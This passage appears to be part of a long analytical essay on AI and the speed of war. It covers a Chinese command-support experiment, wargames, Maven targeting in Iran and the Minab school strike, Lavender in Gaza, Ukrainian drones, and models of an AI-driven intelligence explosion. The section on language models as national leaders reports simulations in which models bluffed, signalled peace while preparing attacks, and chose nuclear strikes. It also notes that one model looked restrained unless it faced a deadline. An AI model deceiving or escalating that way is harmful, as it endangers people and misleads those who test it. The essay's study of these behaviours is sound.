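Chinese researchers reported a smaller gain in speed in an experiment on command. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) attributes the result to a paper that Bo Huang, of the National University of Defense Technology, and colleagues published on March 12, 2026, in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*. Their system uses language models to sort incoming reports for a battalion staff, point out the main dangers and identify what the commander still needs to know. The researchers compared it with five military experts, who averaged 12 years' service, in a simulated beach landing. When jamming disrupted communications, the system still recalled important information with more than 90% accuracy.

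The main result was a 43% gain in speed, but press accounts disagree about what was compared. CW Pakistan reports that the command team acted 43% faster with the AI than without it, while The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the AI itself made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders. Either way, a ten-minute decision would take between six and seven minutes. According to CW Pakistan's headline, China is deploying the system, but the result comes from a simulation, and five experts are too few to represent battalion staffs in general.

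The Defense Post took its account from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper whose report on an earlier paper in the same journal had been disputed. The journal belongs to a research institute of China's state shipbuilder. In January 2024 the newspaper cited the earlier paper to report that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to a model from the technology company Baidu, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the paper described an experiment and did not show a link between Baidu and the military. This dispute is a reason not to read much into short press summaries of Huang's experiment, though it doesn't count against the experiment itself.

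If the figures are roughly right, the gap between 43% and the Air Force's multiples is not surprising. Drafting a weapon plan is a calculation that software can do almost instantly. A battalion staff in a landing also has to wait for reports, discuss them and pass on orders, and the Chinese software helped with only part of this work.

### Wargames with human players

All these experiments tested how well software performs a task. Wargames can also explore how people behave when they or their enemies have such software. RAND, an American research institute, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The players had autonomous forces and could choose how much autonomy to give them. During the conflict they used these settings to show the other side that they were determined to fight. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended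 escalation.

The two findings may be connected. Letting a weapon fire by itself shows resolve partly because the player gives up the chance to hold it back, but the player needs that chance if the other side makes an ambiguous move. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. They concluded that crewed weapons may be better for deterrence.

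The game offers only weak support for the worry about flash wars, because it was a single game in an exploratory study and nobody had real systems of this kind to use in it. If the people running such a game assume that autonomous weapons react at once and read signals badly, they will get escalation. The players' use of autonomy as a threat is more interesting, because they thought of it themselves.

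Another RAND project had the same limitation, and its conclusions were modest. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) put imagined autonomous vehicles into a wargame of a ground battle. They concluded mainly that such games are possible and could help officers and engineers work out together which machines to build.

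A larger set of games showed no sign that a rival's AI changes how people handle a crisis. In early 2023 the think tank CSIS ran crisis simulations as a randomized trial that varied the rival power's level of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had "no observable effect" on strategy. At every level, players tended to combine several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. Horowitz worried that governments might put their missiles on a hair trigger because they *believed* in very fast war, and these players did not react that way. But the trial may have been too small to detect an effect, and players in a conference room may worry less about a surprise attack than a government would.

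### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also let language models make decisions in simulated crises. Two papers from August 2026 extend this work. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests leading models on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether a model shows more restraint when prompted in another language, such as Japanese, because its training text in that language carries different associations. A human adviser's view on nuclear war should not depend on the language of the question, so a model whose answers change with the language would need testing in every language its users speak.

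Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with human results in simulations of four real crises. Each model chose from a fixed list of actions over several rounds and had to justify its choices. At first the models chose much as people had, but their choices diverged as the rounds went on. In their explanations, the models emphasized stability, cooperation and lower risk, and reasoned little about what an opponent might do to them.

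A month earlier, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had reported the opposite tendency. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers, loosely based on the Cold War, in two-player games. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

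Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, so it could bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described them in words, without numbers to show which were more extreme. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model was told it was an accident.

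The models signaled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and they reasoned about what the opponent believed. All three were ready to use nuclear weapons, though they rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. No model ever made a concession or withdrew, even when it was losing badly, though some reduced the violence.

Deadlines made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game and won three-quarters of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended scenarios but was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when time was running out and it faced defeat, so testing it only without deadlines could have made it look safe.

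These deadlines were part of the scenario's story, however, and did not limit how long a model could think. Each side also got one move per turn, so neither could gain by deciding faster. Payne's tournament is therefore almost irrelevant to the tactical-speed thesis. It bears instead on whether a government should want such a model to make or recommend the decision at any speed.

How worrying these results are depends partly on the design of the games. Every one of Payne's games had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout. A player in such a game has less reason to settle than a real leader, who can accept a compromise and stay in office. The accidents in the games could only make things worse. No humans played, so nobody knows whether people would have been much more restrained under the same rules. Payne also argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against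 human reasoning. Solopova and colleagues found cooperative language, and the contrast may come from these differences in design or from the gap between what a model writes in its explanations and what it does.

Earlier tests also found escalation. In the experiment that Rong and Hu cited in the *PLA Daily*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models act as military and foreign-policy decision-makers for different nations, while a separate model described the consequences of their actions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. These rare choices matter more than the average because a government could not recover from a nuclear war. Xu and colleagues got similar experimental results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

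According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the most escalatory and unpredictable of the five models was the only one that had not been trained with human feedback, a common method of making models follow instructions. Aggression therefore depends partly on training, and developers can reduce it. But the models in Payne's games were finished commercial products that developers had trained to behave well, and they still used nuclear weapons.

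The results also depend on how the test is set up. Payne cites an earlier comparison of models with national security experts in a US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Their aggression also changed depending on whether they had to write out a discussion among the players or just state the team's actions. A defense ministry that wanted to use such a model would have to test it with its own prompts and procedures, because reassuring results obtained with different ones might not carry over.

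### An enemy who adapts

In the 2025 sprints the Air Force scored plans on whether they were viable, but a plan with the right weapons and enough fuel can still fail because the enemy expected it. If software always sends the bomber along the route with the fewest radars, an enemy who notices can leave a gap in the radars and put missiles behind it. The consistency that helped the software beat forgetful people in DASH 3 would then be a weakness. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, who helped run DASH 2, described its scenario as a "generic" fight between red and blue, in which blue's aircraft cross over, attack and get out.

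The Air Force's experiments have since come a little closer to including an opponent who thinks. At a DASH event in July 2026 (the date comes from a photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*), a Space Force officer led a mixed crew through scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during play. Henley reported in September, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, that the experiment had focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Ohlund said the participants now faced ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. The article gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Such figures may be harder to produce for these problems, because no one can judge an answer right or wrong until the enemy has responded.

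A direct test of whether the faster side wins would put two staffs against each other, one with the software and one without, and judge them by whether they achieved their aims. The staffs would need to swap roles and play many times, so that practice and luck evened out, and to face the same opponents long enough to learn their habits. The slower staff should be free to spend its time on deception, as the Allies did before Normandy. An article in War on the Rocks calls for similar games, designed like scientific experiments and run many times with calibrated AI players, to get "beyond anecdote".

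Testing this with twenty games of a few hours each would cost far less than one fighter aircraft. The games could show whether a staff that plans in one minute beats a staff that takes 19 minutes, or only produces a bad plan sooner.

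## What recent wars show about tempo

In a war, researchers have no second staff to compare with the first, but they can see how armies use fast software against real targets. The United States has used such software most heavily against Iran, which it and Israel began bombing on February 28, 2026. The main American air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days.

### Maven in the kill chain

The Maven Smart System helped with nearly every step from finding a target to assessing the damage. To find targets, it pools data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals. CSIS reports that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and analysts confirm or reject the label. Maven shows everything on one live map, whereas staff used to consult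 several disconnected systems and sometimes paper printouts.

The user chooses a weapon by comparing the available aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the software also drafted courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors. The software can then read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

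Officially, people confirm what the target is, choose how to attack it and give the order. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions, according to RTÉ. Klare, however, writes that officers "supposedly" review every target. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, finds that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

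CSIS infers from this division of work that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigor. Whether it does depends on how staffs use the time they save. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. If software collected the data instantly, Amdahl's law implies that an analyst could finish about 33 times as many cases without thinking any faster, or ten times as many while thinking about each one more than three times as long. Commanders decide between more cases and more thought per case when they set the pace.

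CSIS also calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Cooper described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, fourteen years before Project Maven began. The two figures can't both describe how many targets the United States could hit in a day. Perhaps the tenfold gain refers to how many targets a staff of a given size can handle.

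Figures on how heavily the armed forces used Maven are even weaker evidence of speed. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. CSIS's figures imply roughly 80,000 users, so the average was 250,000 tokens each, about what Breaking Defense gives for a heavy user of a paid chatbot. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what this use produced in Iran.

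### Intervals and decisions

The first day's rate of about one target every 86 seconds did not last. By March 5 the total was only a little over 2,000, so the second thousand apparently took several days. Over the 38-day campaign, American forces hit 13,000 targets, or about one every 250 seconds. The first day was probably faster because staffs had prepared a target list before the war, as they had for the "hyperwar" of 1991.

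These intervals measure throughput. Under Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of jobs under way in a steady flow equals the rate at which they finish multiplied by the average time each one takes, or latency. Calculating the time per target therefore requires knowing how many targets the staff was working on at once.

| Pace | Interval between targets | Time per target with 20 under way | Time per target with 200 under way |
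|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first day (1,000 in 24 hours) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Iran, whole campaign (13,000 in 38 days) | 253 seconds | 84 minutes | 14 hours |
| Army goal (1,000 an hour) | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 12 minutes |

The 20 and the 200 are only illustrations. The table also leaves out work done before the war, so the actual time spent on each first-day target may have been much longer.

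In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an essay for the magazine Noema, the defense analyst John Arquilla writes that at 1,000 targets an hour, the average strike decision would take under four seconds. Dividing 3,600 seconds by 1,000 gives 3.6, but that is the time per decision only if one person makes all of them, one after another. Arquilla makes the same calculation for the opening weeks in Iran, counting about 500 targets a day and giving each just under three minutes.

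The assumption of a single decider has some merit. If one general had to approve all 500 targets personally in a 12-hour day, each would get 86 seconds no matter how many analysts worked below. But a general can also approve a list of fixed sites in one sitting, days ahead, and many of these targets were fixed. The White House count that Klare cites, for example, includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. Arquilla may well be right that officers were rushed, but the counts alone cannot prove it.

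In the Army exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the work of the 2,000-strong targeting cell of 2003. This comparison measured labor rather than latency or throughput. An army that kept all 2,000 people and gave them Maven could examine each target more closely, or try to hit a hundred times as many if it had the bombs.

American generals have also had latency goals. In 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, wanted to destroy newly found targets in "single-digit minutes". Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes that benchmark as long surpassed. This is plausible for an aircraft already overhead. But a Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880 kilometers per hour, so one launched from 400 kilometers away needs about 27 minutes to arrive, and faster software can't shorten that flight.

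### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base and stood on the same block as the navy's buildings, which Just Security describes as a lawful target.

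Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary military investigation held the United States responsible for the Tomahawk strike. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

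Later reports disagree about why nobody caught it. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst who noticed changes at the site years earlier and wrote a note about them, which went unread because the military's systems did not exchange data. But CNN's sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* attributes this to "expediency". The warnings appeared in the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

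Both accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies. If the note was stuck in a separate database, software that connects databases, as Maven's makers promise theirs does, might have saved the school. If commanders overrode a warning, better software would only have warned them again.

Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That is consistent with what the officials said, since they blame old data and the people who used it. RUSI also calls the strike a human error, though it thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved in handling the target at some stage. Klare considers AI's role unclear.

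The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a report in April, but Central Command kept it. A US official told CNN that the delay was for further examination, because the failures went back years. In early July, the Associated Press reported in a reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. It had still released none by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). President Trump has said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

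If the officials are right, the strike took most of half an hour to reach a building that had been there for years. A fixed target like this did not require a quick decision. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a target's file with a recent satellite picture. Checking the first day's 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 31 people, and the American buildup before the war had lasted weeks. A picture might not have proved that the building was a school, but it could have given someone a reason to look again. The commanders' own schedule created the hurry, whereas in the tactical-speed thesis the enemy does.

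Assessment, the last step of the kill chain, went far more slowly than the rest. Cohen reports that within a week the early stages of the damage review had pointed to American responsibility. A third stage, in which analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence, would normally follow a notable strike, but it had not begun by early July. The US official said the independent investigation was supposed to replace it, but other sources disputed this. Central Command also restricted access to interviews with the people involved, although commanders still ordering strikes could have learned from them. In Boyd's terms, the force observed and acted faster but was slow to correct its orientation.

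### What the speed achieved in Iran

American officials describe the pace as an advantage in itself. Cooper said AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that the military believes picking new targets so quickly kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. The White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defense targets among the 13,000.

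Those numbers show what American forces hit but don't measure what the hits accomplished. Arquilla argues that bombing an enemy's homeland has seldom won a war by itself, citing Korea and Vietnam among other cases, and that the Iran campaign "clearly failed to cow Tehran into submission".

The war's outcome so far supports him. People Daily's *Traffic resumes through Strait of Hormuz as US-Iran deal takes effect* lists Trump's aims as destroying Iran's nuclear weapons program, ending its ability to strike its neighbors, stopping its support for allied militants and making it possible for Iranians to topple their leaders. Trump had achieved none of them when he signed an agreement in June. The first strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son Mojtaba succeeded him and said Trump had signed "out of desperation", as BNN Bloomberg's *First tankers cross strait under Iran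 deal* (2026) reports.

The agreement did not last. In July, American forces struck Iran again in retaliation for attacks on merchant ships, according to the day-by-day account in ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) found in August that two major diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting but produced no lasting agreement. On September 24, negotiators were discussing a phased plan in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). The crisis in the strait was still going on in early December.

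Arquilla's essay is less convincing as a verdict on AI. A slower campaign might have achieved even less, and no targeting software could have made the war's aims easier to reach by bombing. But the war counts against the claim that the side that automates more will win. The United States had by far the more automated targeting, yet its faster kill chain did not stop Iran from blocking a shipping lane. That blockade was Iran's most effective weapon, and it worked slowly, by raising fuel prices over months.

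### Twenty-second checks in Gaza

The counts from Iran don't show how long a person looked at each target, but there is testimony about this for Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender, which processed masses of data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied on it almost completely, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and their homes for possible air strikes.

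One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". According to a passage quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), they normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male. This check would not catch a man wrongly marked as a fighter.

An officer quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets* spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human". If "dozens" means 60, the checks took 20 minutes a day, while an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes per target. The officer surely had other duties, but lack of time can't fully explain such short checks, which suggests that the army kept them short as a matter of policy. The strike itself may have been urgent, since a man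 at home can leave, but someone could have studied whether he was a fighter days earlier.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a statement to The Guardian. It denied using AI that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one, and described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that every strike requires an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

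The IDF and the officers plainly disagree about what the software did. Their accounts of the checks conflict less directly, because the IDF cited its directives and the officers described their practice. An army can require an independent examination and still have officers who finish one in 20 seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Months earlier, the IDF had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to another entry in the AI Incident Database.

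The testimony comes from anonymous officers who spoke to a single journalist. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully check their accounts unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders, but judges that the evidence points to a use of AI "more about speed than accuracy".

If the officers are right, Lavender kept people formally in the loop but left them little to decide. Hamas had no fast software of its own, so an officer who took eight minutes would not have fallen behind a machine opponent. Commanders seem simply to have wanted more targets than careful review would have given them.

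### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI now controls small drones during part of an attack. In the usual method, as Arquilla describes it, one person guides several drones toward the battle area and identifies the targets, and AI carries out the final strike. The software also takes over if Russian jamming cuts the radio link to the operator.

Jamming explains this autonomy better than slow human reflexes do. A drone flying at 90 kilometers per hour covers its last 500 meters in 20 seconds, enough time for a trained pilot to steer it. But the signal is most likely to fail in those seconds, because the drone is flying low and close to the enemy's jammers. Husain gave Fortune (2026) the same reason for autonomy in the Iran war: drones had to operate without human guidance when the enemy jammed their signals.

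The other reason is a shortage of pilots. Arquilla writes that Ukraine makes thousands more drones than it has trained operators, so it gains if one person can supervise several. Singer predicted both motives in 2009.

Software of this kind raises the share of drones that hit, which can matter more than speed. If jamming and pilot error make four out of five drones miss, a unit needs five drones, on average, for each hit. Guidance software that raises the hit rate to one in two cuts that to two drones, though each drone takes as long to arrive as before. Hit rates vary a great deal with the weather, the target and the strength of the jamming, so results from a manufacturer's test range are a poor guide to performance at the front.

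People also still do more than the word "autonomous" suggests, because someone picks the target before the software takes over. An AMRAAM missile likewise finds its own way to an aircraft that the pilot has already judged hostile. Arquilla calls the Ukrainian drones "truly a quantum leap". They are certainly far cheaper than an AMRAAM and available in far greater numbers, but they are a smaller advance in handing decisions from people to machines.

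Quick strikes in Ukraine have not led to quick advances. According to Arquilla, Russian troops have gained less ground per day than the British did in the Somme offensive of 1916. The strikes are probably one reason the front moves so slowly. An attacker has to gather vehicles and troops to break through, and gathering them risks heavy losses because drones can find and hit them within minutes. Both armies have such drones, so neither gets far, and the result has been closer to a siege. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected something like this when they argued that AI could make wars longer.

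### A contest measured in weeks

Drone makers and their opponents in Ukraine adapt to each other much more slowly. One army starts jamming the frequency that the other's drones use. The other switches frequencies, and the first then jams a wider range of them. Some drones now trail a thin optical fiber, which radio jammers can't affect, and others carry software that guides them over the last stretch to the target. Each measure works until the enemy finds a counter, often within weeks.

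This cycle has its own latency. It begins when a unit notices that its drones have stopped hitting their targets. Engineers then have to find out why, change the design and test it. Factories have to build the new version, and drivers have to take it to the front. People do most of this work, and some of it is physical, such as soldering and transport.

Suppose each new version of a drone works for four weeks before the enemy counters it, and the next version takes another three weeks to arrive. The drones are effective for four weeks out of seven, or 57% of the time. If the makers cut the delay to one week, the drones are effective for four weeks out of five, or 80%. Software that made each drone react a tenth of a second sooner would help very little in the weeks when the drone couldn't reach its target.

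Neither thesis quite describes this contest, because it runs over many engagements and better drones do not design their successors. AI could still shorten the cycle, since software engineers already use it to write code faster. An army would benefit most when the fix is a software update it can send to every drone overnight. If the fix needs a new antenna, Amdahl's law applies again, and the time needed to make and deliver the antennas limits the gain.

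### How close these wars came to hyperwar

Hyperwar, as Allen and Husain define it, requires a decision cycle that is nearly instant and involves people hardly at all. The bombing of Iran did not clearly meet either condition. People ordered the strikes, and the interval between explosions doesn't show that the decision cycle was short. By the officers' account, Lavender came close to removing people from the cycle, but it had little to do with the need for speed, because the officers could have taken longer. A Ukrainian drone meets both conditions for a few seconds at the end of its flight, after a person has chosen its target.

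Husain told Fortune that the United States was using AI in the Iran war to *compress* the OODA loop, chiefly in interpreting satellite and electronic data, in tactical decisions and in drones that act alone under jamming. He did not call the war a hyperwar. His account fairly describes all three wars, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in *On Hyperwar*, because people can still be part of a much shorter loop.

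A swarm like the one that attacked the first destroyer would need software that can do much more than finish one drone's attack for its operator. The software would have to tell targets from decoys and civilians by itself and divide the targets among many drones. Arquilla expects such swarms and calls coordinating them "a relatively straightforward programming matter". Adams wrote almost the same thing in 2001.

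## Machine speed in AI research: models and measurements

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing, considered a machine that could design its own successor, which none of the targeting software in these wars did. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

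The argument leaves open how long each improvement takes. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first. If each generation of machines works twice as fast as the last but must do three times as much work to produce the next, the machines keep improving, but more and more slowly.

### The growth model

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, puts this contest into a simple model. A single AI writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come even faster. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. The dividing line is four papers, which two AIs write in two months, the same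 time the first doubling took.

The general version has two quantities. The software level *S* is the amount of useful thinking that a fixed set of chips can do, and *R* is all the research anyone has done so far. The model connects them by

*S* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup>

where *r* stands for the returns to research. Each time *R* doubles, *S* doubles *r* times. Once AI does all the research, new research arrives at a rate proportional to *S*, because doubling the software level has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers.

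To double *S*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. Each doubling therefore needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new research as the one before, but the workforce doing it is twice as large, so it takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>/2 times as long. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and if it is less than 1, each is slower. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

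| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 12 months | 7.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 years |

At *r* = 1.2 the acceleration is hard to notice at first without good measurements, since three doublings take 32 months instead of 36. But the doubling times keep shrinking, and the total time never exceeds 110 months, no matter how many doublings there are. Taken literally, the model predicts infinitely good software after about nine years. That can't happen, so *r* must fall at some point as software approaches the physical limits of the chips. Forethought sees no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above human ability.

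The starting pace matters too, because progress could be very fast for a year even if *r* is below 1, while an intelligence explosion needs *r* above 1. Forethought estimates that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, a compromise between figures of eight months for training language models and about four for running them. It guesses that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling then took one month and *r* were only 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in under a year before the slowdown became obvious.

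### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research, because in this model *r* is the ratio of two growth rates. For algorithms in general, Forethought divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by programming workforce growth of about 7% a year to get 4. It warns that the assumptions behind this figure are shaky. The other estimates in the table come from the research group Epoch AI, whose image-recognition analysis measured effort by the number of researchers in the field.

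| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8–2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought puts the most weight on image recognition, the closest of these fields to today's leading AI, and adds that Epoch's preliminary work suggested a value at least as high for language models. It then raises its estimate to account for methods that improve a model after its main training. These multiply the gains from better training and might double *r*. Accounting for new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly leave out, might double it again. Forethought's best guess for *r* is 1 to 4.

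These adjustments are judgments, and without them the range for image recognition includes values below 1, at which progress would slow. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified. It finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and proposes targeted experiments instead of more curve-fitting. One could, for example, give teams of researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much they discover. That would address the largest gap in the estimates, which all come from decades when researchers' computing power grew every year.

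### Computing power, training time and missing skills

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, makes software progress proportional to labor<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. If computing power is fixed and better software only adds labor, research proceeds at a rate proportional to *S*<sup>0.55</sup>, and progress accelerates only if 0.55 × *r* exceeds 1, or *r* exceeds about 1.8. At *r* = 1.2, which produced an explosion in the table, progress would now slow, with a first doubling of 12 months followed by doublings of 14.6 and 17.8 months.

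Forethought's main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If each doubling of *S* halves that requirement, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold returns to 1. The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments are good enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that they often are. But growing hardware may also have made discoveries easier for past researchers, because each new scale let them try methods that nobody had been able to try before. With a fixed stock of chips, that advantage would end. Forethought lowers its guess for *r* to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason, so by its own estimate, progress with fixed hardware could speed up or slow down.

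Training takes time as well. If each generation of AI needs a two-month training run, there can be no more than six generations a year, however many AI researchers there are. But a developer can use an efficiency gain to shorten the run. In Forethought's example, methods become 30 times as efficient. The developer uses a factor of three to cut the run from two months to 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

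The model also assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people still do part of it, that part limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the human tenth took as long as before, research could be at most ten times as fast.

METR has tested how much of the work AI can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. On largely software tasks, time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have reached up to 27 hours. Steady doubling is fast, but it is what the growth model gives at *r* = 1. A doubling time that kept getting shorter would be evidence of acceleration.

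The models did worse at tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, as its own staff do, and the staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models by letting them practice on problems where software can check the answer, but no program can immediately check whether a new research direction is a good one. People may therefore remain the slow step in research even if AI writes excellent code. How long this lasts is hard to predict, since Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

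### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is based on this loop. Aschenbrenner thought AI might be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, when companies would have enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers. Human researchers had been making AI algorithms about three times as efficient each year. If the automated researchers made progress ten times as fast, they would achieve a decade of gains, or a 100,000-fold improvement, within a year. Aschenbrenner assumed only a tenfold speedup from so many researchers because a shortage of computing power would limit their experiments.

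Aschenbrenner expected a decisive military advantage from this, mainly through better weapons. Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the American technological lead over Iraq in 1991, and that it might produce sensors that find nuclear submarines, or mouse-sized drones that sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces. The leading side would have done decades of military research in a few years, and would probably win even if its officers made each decision slowly. Someone would still have to build the weapons, however, and a better algorithm for training AI does not do that by itself. Aschenbrenner expected AI to speed up factories too, but that is a further prediction.

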